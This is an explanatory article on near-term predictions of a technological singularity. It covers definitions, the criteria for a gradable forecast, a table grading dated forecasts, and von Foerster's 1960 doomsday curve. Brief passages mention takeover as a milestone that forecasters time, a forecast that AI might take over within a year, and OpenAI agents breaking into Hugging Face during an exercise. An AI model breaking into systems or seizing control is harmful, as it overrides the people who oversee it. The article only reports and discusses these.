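# Near-term predictions of a technological singularity and their track record

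## What is a singularity, and what would a prediction of one have to state?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast for anyone to follow or control. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and some have predicted dates for it since the 1960s. They took the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists also borrowed it, for the centre of a black hole. Applied to technology, the word is a metaphor that writers interpret differently, so two people who predict "the singularity" may mean different events.

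### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is one sentence in an obituary. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. These gave the appearance, he wrote, of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. There are no thinking machines in the sentence and there is no date. It is also Ulam's paraphrase, though it now circulates as a quotation from von Neumann. (Ulam remarks on the next page that his friend's forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War were mostly right, and that after the war he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and was wrong.)

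The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) introduced machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is a high threshold. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An explosion requires that machines keep improving machines without human help and that each round be quicker than the one before. The second condition does not follow from the first, and Good's argument leaves it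 unstated.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the second premise and gave the word its present use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence would include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and compared it to the opaque wall that science-fiction writers had begun to hit when they tried to extrapolate honestly into the future. He thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the Singularity, and without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He considered AI one of several possible routes to superhuman intellect. Computer networks might also "wake up" together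 with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly that it transforms human life irreversibly. The period ends in the merger of human thinking with technology. In his account, growth stays finite throughout, and the curve appears to break only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

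### Three meanings, and one set of facts

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. One of them, the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, is close to the reverse of the others. Most usage falls into three groups. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, had set these out as rival schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

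The first meaning of "singularity" is accelerating technology. The modest claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The second meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. The third meaning is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The modest claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds would differ in kind from this one. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee anything about that world, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being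 as smart as it is.

Yudkowsky points out that the modest claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, rejects both the horizon and the claim that progress would jump to machine speed once machines did the work. This conflict matters for predicting dates because only the first school's smooth curves yield one. Good described what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but his argument does not cover when somebody will build one.

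Suppose that between 2030 and 2045 the pace of invention doubles every five years. Human researchers still design each new generation of AI, though with better AI tools, and the trend is so regular that companies plan their factories around it. Someone who uses "singularity" to mean accelerating technology can fairly say that it has come. If the word means an intelligence explosion, the singularity has not begun, because no machine has designed its successor. In the horizon sense, these years are nearly the opposite of a singularity, because forecasting has seldom been so easy. A prediction of "the singularity by 2045" would therefore be true under the first meaning and false under the other two, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

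When the heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of them had defined it. He then tested several definitions against the present: growth that accelerates beyond human control, a merger of people with machines, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine. He found that none of them fitted. He rejected the first because people can still switch the systems off. That rebuts the loss of control but not the acceleration, so someone who defines the singularity as accelerating growth alone could accept all of Marcus's facts and still say that it is under way.

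Some people have given up on the word "singularity". *The technological singularity definition* (2016), a post on the blog of a scholarly volume about singularity hypotheses, reports doubts about whether a term with such conflicting senses means anything. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) no longer use the term much. They talk about more specific concepts instead, though these also get confused with one another.

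### AGI, superintelligence, self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though forecasters set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Both terms describe levels of ability, while recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. An intelligence explosion is RSI in which each round goes faster than the last until the systems far surpass people. RSI could instead slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them. The singularity is a claim about how these developments would affect the world.

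Some scholars use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" to mean the same thing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, uses both for a rapid rise to superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use both for a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes one driven by better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to take over chip production too. These would happen over very different timescales, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

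Reporting a forecast of AGI as a forecast of the singularity is more misleading the longer the expected gap between the two, and the founders of the subject disagreed about that gap. Vinge had little doubt that once people could build a machine equal to themselves, they or it would build a better one shortly afterwards, so on his view the substitution would change the date very little. Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation more than a decade before his Singularity. The substitution also distorts probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and that, if it does, superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the same date. Her probability of superintelligence by 2030 is 25 per cent. A headline that reports her 50 per cent as the probability of a singularity at least doubles that figure.

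The current debate has added narrower milestones, which help if people keep to them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post of November 2026, describes two from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, is AI that can fully automate AI research and development, though not necessarily other work. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second, because one can set an SAR to work on building better AI. He also lists six different things that people time when they talk about their "timelines":

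- the arrival of an AI system with some particular capability
- an effect on the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome
- the moment when AI has taken over AI research and people are out of the loop
- a visible takeover by AI
- the death of everyone

Someone could put the first of these next year and the last at never.

### When it comes and how long it takes

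A claim about how long a singularity will take is different from a claim about when it will start. One person may believe that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence will take seven days and start in 2090, while another may think that it has already begun and will take forty years. Sandberg sorts singularities by speed, from ones that would run on the timescale of computers to ones that would run on the timescale of history, but that sorting does not set a calendar date. The arithmetic of self-improvement does not set one either. If AI doubles its speed in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, the steps add up to four years, whenever the first one begins.

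Vinge separated the date when superhuman intelligence arrives from the speed of what follows. He predicted it would arrive within thirty years, then asked what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". His readers have sometimes confused the two, and the terms add to the confusion. Researchers call the transition to superintelligence a "takeoff", and argue over whether it will be fast or slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is known for predicting a slow takeoff. AISafety.info explains that by "slow" he means continuous, that such a takeoff may still become very fast, and that he considers an intelligence explosion very likely. "Slow" therefore describes how the transition unfolds, not when it happens. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

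Predicting how long the change would take requires different evidence from predicting when it will start. To estimate its length, a forecaster needs to know how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, and what else, such as experiments or factories, would hold it back. To estimate its start, a forecaster needs to know how far present systems are from doing that research at all. But the length of the change affects what a predicted date means. If the change lasts twenty years, two people can watch the same events and honestly record dates twenty years apart, because one recorded the beginning and the other the end. The difference hardly matters if the change lasts a week.

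Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is especially hard to date because it has no clear first day. Mowshowitz writes that it is "not technically one singular moment". Programmers lean on AI tools a little, then heavily, then barely check the work. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which RSI has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. That seems right for conversation, but a forecast needs a marker chosen in advance, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to choose the one that fits the date they gave.

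### What a gradable prediction contains

A prediction can be graded if a stranger could check on a stated day whether it came true. It has to state an event, a time window, a probability and the conditions it depends on.

The predicted event must be observable. The SAR doesn't fully meet this requirement, because AI may take over research gradually, and someone would have to judge when the part left to people has become too small to matter. A good forecast specifies who will make that judgment, or what measurement will be used instead.

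The window is the period in which the event is predicted to happen. Vinge cited a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years. "Within thirty years" is useful only if the reader knows who said it and when. To avoid that ambiguity, Vinge named calendar years, saying that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. An event outside those years would count against his prediction, but a prediction of "soon" can't be checked this way because it sets neither an earliest nor a latest date.

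However, "I'll be surprised" does not state a probability, so one reader will take it for 80 per cent and another for 95. Good's "more probable than not", which he attached to an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, at least sets a lower bound of 50 per cent. Even a numerical forecast is hard to refute on its own, because an event given a 40 per cent chance can fail to happen without showing that the forecast was wrong. But numbers let others collect many forecasts and check their calibration, meaning whether events given a 40 per cent chance happen about 40 per cent of the time.

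Conditions are the circumstances under which the forecaster means to be held to the claim. Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though "not so far under", and adds that he would be surprised, if not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to an SAR appeared by the end of 2028. His forecast has all four parts, though each is somewhat imprecise. The condition that nobody slows AI down is reasonable, because governments or companies may well intervene, and the forecast would then no longer apply. But unless the forecaster settles beforehand what counts as slowing down, such as whether a few weeks' pause at one company would be enough, almost any miss can be excused.

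A common claim is that "the singularity is only a few years away." Here is one version that could be graded, with figures chosen only for illustration.

> There is a 30 per cent probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, an AI company will release a flagship model for which AI systems chose, ran and judged all the research experiments, while people only approved budgets and safety checks, and that an outside auditor with access to the company's records will confirm this by the end of that period. The forecast lapses if, before the period ends, a law or binding agreement halts the leading developers' training of larger models for more than six months in total.

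On 1 January 2030, anyone with the auditor's report could mark this forecast true, false or lapsed. However, it now covers only the onset of RSI. Someone who also expects the change to be quick needs a second forecast, such as that AI systems will outperform the best human specialists in each of twenty named fields within twelve months of such a release. The horizon meaning is the hardest to turn into a testable forecast. One could predict that, after a given date, expert forecasts made a year ahead will do no better than guesswork. Even if that proved true, it would not show whether a superhuman mind was the cause.

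## Which near dates have been named, and what happened when they came?

Most predictions that people cite as failed forecasts of a singularity were about something smaller, such as a machine that could do any human job or a computer with the power of a brain. Only a few forecasters gave a date for runaway self-improvement itself. Some of those dates have passed without it happening, and some that people list as failures have not arrived yet.

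### A historian's square roots

The American historian Henry Adams named a near date before electronic computers existed. In an essay signed 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he imagined human thought as a current that speeds up from one phase of history to the next. He supposed that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years had given way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that if the mechanical phase ran for an extra century, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

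Both years have passed, but it is hard to say what should have happened in them. Adams allowed that thought might subside into an indefinitely long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. He gave neither outcome a probability and left it to physicists to find the right formula.

The arithmetic would not have supported a firmer claim. The extra century moves the date by 104 years, although Adams called its effect on the last phase negligible, and it does change the length of that phase by only a few months. He also considered ending the mechanical phase in about 1870, when the dynamo turned people towards electrical ideas. By his own rule, thought would then have reached its limit in about 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay. The result also depends on the unit used. The square root of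 300 years is about seventeen years, but the square root of the same period in months (3,600) is 60 months, or five years.

### What the founders of AI expected

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of 34 predictions, dates this prediction to 1965, which makes the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many famous predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. The forecast failed by either deadline.

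Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant AI as capable as a person. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in manual work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. This is weak evidence for a milder reading, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Even if machines did every job better, people could keep some jobs while the machines were used where their lead was greatest. Simon could therefore have meant his sentence literally. He did not predict that the machines would improve themselves, so this is a failed forecast of AGI but not of an intelligence explosion.

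In a 1957 talk, Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser's quotations show that he kept changing its date. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, which would lead to the explosion, would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named a single year, 1978, and a cost of 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10".

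Good's argument in 1962 started from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce a human baby, but humans had existed for only about the last million. He inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one like the baby Newton only slightly more again. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. The argument assumes that steps which took evolution longer are also harder for engineers. It also gives no reason to expect the lizard-level machine by any particular year, and the predicted date depends on that step.

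All of Good's dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine, though some of the failures count against him more than others. He gave 1978 as a guess "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he claimed only a probability above 50 per cent. His last range, 1984 to 2004, was wide and still missed. The wait he expected also did not shrink over time. It was about twenty years in 1959, sixteen in 1962 and twenty-four in 1970.

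### The quotation that Minsky denied

The shortest of the early forecasts is attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who may never have made it. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would begin to educate itself, reach genius level within months and have incalculable powers a few months later. If Minsky said this, he predicted an intelligence explosion that would start between 1973 and 1978 and take less than a few years. According to Darrach, many of Minsky's colleagues found the timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years, but all those Darrach consulted agreed that such a machine would come.

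Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and, in an interview published in 1997, called the quotation "made up". There are other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project that Darrach visited, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach describes watching the robot push a ramp across a room and roll up it, but Raphael said that the team had been changing computers and had never demonstrated anything to Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

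Minsky denied the *Life* quotation, but it is less certain what he believed in 1970. In the 1997 interview he recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest endorsement of that joke by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, after AI researchers had become more cautious. Minsky had been openly optimistic before the *Life* article, writing in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That prediction is enough to count him among the forecasters who were wrong. In 1982, according to American Heritage, he called the AI problem one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken. Any source that attributes the *Life* quotation to him should include his denial, but the entry in Boys Who Cried AI omits it.

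### Dates from computing power

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The researchers who collected the forecasts Muehlhauser used found only three individual predictions of it published between 1971 and 1992, although companies invested heavily in AI during the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where a machine would match their estimate of the human brain's.

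According to the archive Boys Who Cried AI, Moravec was "confident" in 1988 that growth in computer hardware would bring computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. No such computer existed in 2010. Boys Who Cried AI adds that his hardware extrapolation held and only the abilities failed to appear. Whether the hardware was sufficient depends on how powerful one thinks the brain is, and experts disagreed enormously about that. At a 1992 workshop described by Vinge, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years.

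Vinge based his date largely on the same hardware trend, but more cautiously. He thought the software would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described how he might be wrong altogether. If single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would be very powerful machines that never "wake up".

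In later comments published with a reprint of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) added what he by then considered the strongest argument against a singularity. People might build hardware with enough raw power and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. If that problem is serious, at least for a time, we would expect Moravec's date to fail, as it did.

### Has Vinge's forecast failed?

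The Boys Who Cried AI entry *Vernor Vinge* gives his forecast a deadline of 2023 and marks it closed. It quotes the abstract of his essay, which predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. According to the entry, the forecast is closed because when 2023 came, there was no superhuman intelligence and the human era had not ended.

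Vinge delivered the essay in March 1993, and in its main text he repeated his belief that greater-than-human intelligence would be created "during the next thirty years". Taken alone, that statement implies a deadline of March 2023.

Two sentences later, Vinge says he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, so his round number was loose. He offers the range as "more specific", which makes it the fairer version to grade. In a 2003 note included in the reprint, he still finds the range reasonable. On that reading, nobody can finish grading the forecast until the end of 2030, though the first half has held because no singularity occurred before 2005.

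The archive's grade is also based on a stronger event than the one in the quotation. Having the means to create something is different from having created it, and "shortly after" puts the end of the human era after the thirty-year period. A strict grader could still argue that the means were missing in 2023 too, but would need a way to recognise them before anyone had used them, and Vinge did not provide one.

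His forecast is hard to prove wrong for two other reasons. Any of four routes would satisfy it, including computer networks and improvements to the human brain. He also gave no probability, so an arrival in 2035 would surprise him without strictly refuting anything he wrote. It would be reasonable to call the forecast wrong if 2030 ends with no superhuman intelligence of any kind, but it is too early to do so now.

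The same archive contains three closed entries under the heading "Singularity", and the other two are not clear failures either. One is a 2017 remark by Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. He predicted that the singularity would happen within thirty years and that computers would surpass people on the IQ test within a year. The compilers closed the entry because the one-year claim failed, but the deadline for the singularity is 2047. The other entry is by Yudkowsky.

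### Yudkowsky's early dates

The closed entry quotes a 1996 passage by Yudkowsky about AI whose speed doubles at ever shorter intervals once it reaches human equivalence. The archive lists 2021 as the deadline, but the quoted lines contain no calendar date, so they don't show what was predicted for that year.

A better test is a forecast that the archive dates to 2001 and lists under "Superintelligence", because it gives dates for an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Yudkowsky guessed that the final stage of "seed AI, going critical" would occur between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. By seed AI he meant a program designed to improve its own design, which would go critical as a nuclear chain reaction does. No AI system was improving itself in that way in 2010 or in 2020, so both his range and his best guess were wrong.

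According to a remark attributed to him, he set the range by starting from his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside them. If so, he meant the range to be fairly safe, and missing it counts more against his judgement than missing the best guess.

Yudkowsky also named 2005 as a "target date". He thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it through AI if someone gave him $100 million a year. The Singularity Institute, which he co-founded, hoped to finish by about 2008. These were goals, and nobody provided the funding that the first depended on, so they should not count as failed predictions.

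He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. That is a good reason not to present the early dates as his current opinion, but it doesn't change whether those predictions were accurate.

### One year, one day, one week

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has made some of the shortest-term forecasts. In the archive's quotations, he said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in 2024 that it would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Both dates have passed, and on the ordinary reading both forecasts failed, because no system in 2025 could do everything that a capable person can do. Musk did not specify what he meant by "smarter", however, and AI systems by then beat most people at many particular tests, so a defender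 could argue that he was right in some other sense of the word.

The second half of Musk's 2024 forecast, that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, is still open. In 2026 he gave 2031 for much the same event, two years later than his earlier date. Keenable's *Counted statement by statement, the missed-deadline record grows to 44 claims* (2026), an unsigned tally of AI deadlines missed by August 2026, has six entries for Musk, more than for anyone else, and four of them are about self-driving cars. Since the tally includes only misses, it can't show how often Musk or anyone else was right.

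Not every forecaster keeps moving the date later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2029 to 2034. By 2026 he expected it around 2030, "plus or minus a year", a narrower range that falls within his earlier one.

Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI, made a forecast that is due soon. He told an audience in early 2024 that AGI and then superintelligence would arrive within three to eight years, probably by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027, according to The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He based this on the recent growth of narrow AI, Kurzweil's general rule that technology advances exponentially, and his own project to build AGI by connecting many narrow systems. The article, whose author does not claim to be an expert, gives much weight only to the last of these. Goertzel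 had himself conceded that large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT) were not on the path to AGI, so their rapid growth was poor evidence that AGI was near. His own project at least offered a route, though nobody knew whether connected narrow systems would amount to a general one. Goertzel admitted that the job might need a quantum computer with a million qubits "or something". If he meant that seriously, he should have given considerable probability to dates after 2032.

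The shortest forecasts in the archive Boys Who Cried AI, Son's about IQ tests and Musk's about 2025, look one year ahead, and neither man predicted a full singularity within that year. Nobody in the archive forecast a singularity within a week of speaking or for a particular week. Some people have named a single day far in advance. The writer Terence McKenna chose 21 December 2012, using a "timewave" of novelty that he derived from the *I Ching*, the ancient Chinese book of divination. The day passed without the transformation he expected. Other single days, such as von Foerster's 13 November 2026 and Pedersen's 18 July 2034, come from curves fitted to data. When people working on AI have forecast a large event, the most precise date they have given is a calendar year, such as Good's 1978 or Musk's 2025.

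The table lists the main cases. A forecast is "open" if the period it covers has not ended. The wording for Moravec, Yudkowsky, Son, Musk, Hassabis and Bostrom follows Boys Who Cried AI, which quotes them with little context.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Window | Stated confidence | Reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches its limit | 1921, or about 2025 | None | Each phase lasts the square root of the last | Both years passed; event too vague to check |
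| Herbert Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Machines can do any human work | By 1980 or 1985 | Stated flatly | Rapid growth in what programs could do | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | A guess | A lizard-level machine leads cheaply to a human-level one | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Over 50 per cent | Machines can design better machines | Missed |
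| I. J. Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | A revision of his earlier dates | Missed |
| Attributed to Marvin Minsky, 1970 | Average human intelligence, then rapid self-education | 1973 to 1978 | "Quiet certitude", according to Darrach | None quoted | Missed, but Minsky denied the quotation |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | Around 2010 | "Confident" | Growth of computing power | Missed |
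| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Would be surprised otherwise | Mainly the hardware trend | Open |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Made a case for believing it | Not in the quotation | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Self-improving AI goes critical | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | A guess | Seed AI | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the Singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Specific years | Exponential trends in technology | Open |
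| Masayoshi Son, 2017 | Singularity | By 2047 | Stated flatly | Not in the quotation | Open; his one-year claim about IQ tests missed |
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | By 2025 | "I think" | Not in the quotation | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, then than all combined | 2025 and 2029 | "Probably" | Not in the quotation | First part missed; second open |
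| Ben Goertzel, 2024 | AGI and superintelligence | 2027 to 2032 | Likely by 2030 | Growth of narrow AI, exponential trends, his own project | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 | "Maybe" | Not in the quotation | Open |

The AI Futures Project's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 is also open.

### Claims that it has already begun

In January 2026 Musk announced that the singularity was already here, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same on a podcast that summer. Marcus traces similar statements by Musk back to 2017, and points out that Altman had already made the claim in a 2025 blog post that never defined the term.

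Boys Who Cried AI quotes Altman as saying in 2025 both that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. The two statements are consistent if the event horizon is taken as a metaphor from physics, although Marcus calls Altman's post self-contradictory. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and a falling object crosses it before it reaches the singularity at the centre. On this reading, Altman was claiming that the singularity had become unavoidable, which is harder to check than a claim that it had happened.

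Vinge had anticipated this sort of dispute. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one, which would last years and might leave even its beginning and end open to debate. In comments he added to his 1993 essay, he wrote that a hard takeoff would reach superhuman control in a few hundred hours, while a soft one would take decades or perhaps more than a century. A completed hard takeoff would be obvious, so if Musk and Altman are right, they must be describing the start of a soft one. Because that start has no agreed marker, people can easily announce it at any time.

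If superhuman intelligence did arrive in 2026, Vinge's forecast would have come true four years before its 2030 limit. Few people who accept the announcements seem to have concluded this, perhaps because the speakers do not claim to have built the superhuman mind that Vinge required.

Marcus's main objection was that none of the company heads had defined "singularity", but he also offered evidence that it had not come. He had bet the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks that AI as good as the best human should be able to do, and by his own count current systems could do at most two. He also said that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, some people took this as a sign that AI was out of control. Marcus answered that a person at OpenAI had started the exercise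 and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in.

The ten tasks are his best evidence, because a machine that cannot match human experts is not the ultraintelligent machine that Good described. They are weaker evidence on whether a soft takeoff has started, since AI could speed up AI research long before it could do everything on such a list. The hiring figures are similarly limited, because they are evidence about whether the economy has been transformed, and one would expect research to change first. His point about definitions is harder to answer, because without a definition, neither the tasks nor the hiring figures could refute what Musk and Altman said, and no achievement by their companies could confirm it.

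Marcus preferred Hassabis's phrase, that people were standing in the "foothills" of the singularity, and called it safer. It is safer because a foothill can be any distance from the summit, although Hassabis went on to give a date for AGI. Marcus doubts that there will be a single moment that later generations call the Singularity, but predicts that if there is one, it will not come this decade. If his decade ends with 2029, 2030 is the only year that fits both his prediction and Vinge's expectation.

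## Can the date be read off a growth curve?

Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026 and Pedersen's of 18 July 2034 both come from curves that reach infinity on a definite day, which most growth curves never do. A quantity that grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate, doubles in equal stretches of time, so it becomes enormous but always stays finite. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes forty years, the second twenty, the third ten and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into eighty years, and the blow-up date is the end of those eighty years.

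### From a rule of growth to a date

Let N be the size of something that grows, such as a population, and suppose that it follows the rule

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

where a is a positive constant. Growth per head is then aN^k. If k is zero, growth per head is always a, however large the population becomes. The solution is N(t) = N(0)e^(at), which is exponential and finite for every t. If k is greater than zero, growth per head rises with size. Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating gives

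N^(−k) = C − akt

where the constant C depends on the starting size. The right-hand side is a falling straight line, so it reaches zero at some time T, and N^(−k) can only be zero if N is infinite. Writing the line as ak(T − t) and solving for N gives

N(t) = [ak(T − t)]^(−1/k)

and T is the blow-up date.

The time left until T is therefore 1 divided by the product of k and the current growth rate. A population growing by 2 per cent a year would reach T in fifty years if k = 1, and in a hundred years if k = ½. So a forecaster needs to know both the growth rate and k, which has to be estimated from past changes in the growth rate. Those changes are much harder to measure than the current rate.

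No planet can hold infinitely many people, so population growth must stop following the equation by the blow-up date at the latest. The change could come much earlier, and the equation can't be used to predict what growth will look like afterward.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department applied this equation to the human population. They accepted that animals in a limited space compete, so a larger population usually grows more slowly. But people communicate, and can join forces against nature until they act almost like a single player. A larger population might do this better, so growth per head might rise with population size.

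To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of encyclopaedias, almanacs and official statistics, and discarded any that seemed to be copies of others. They then used least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest total squared error, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent 0.99 corresponds to 1/k in the general solution, so k is about 1.01. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve. The date had an error of 5.5 years either way, which gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032. The famous date of Friday 13 November therefore came from the decimals in 2026.87. Strictly, 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Saturday 14 November, but a hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so the rounded figure also covers the Friday.

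Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was robust. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the formula, with the evidence of his own time, to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves could do it to within about ten. These margins apply only if the rule keeps holding, and they are not evidence that it will. Von Foerster and colleagues knew that the rule had limits when extended into the past, since it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the origin of the universe.

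Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted to intensify a dispute about population control. Optimists thought technology would always feed the extra people, while pessimists expected famine. The co-authors agreed with the optimists about food, but concluded that their own great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". They wanted society to keep the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Some later journalists missed this. LADbible's *Chilling mathematical equation predicted 'exact date' world will end* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers, everyone had 308 days left to live.

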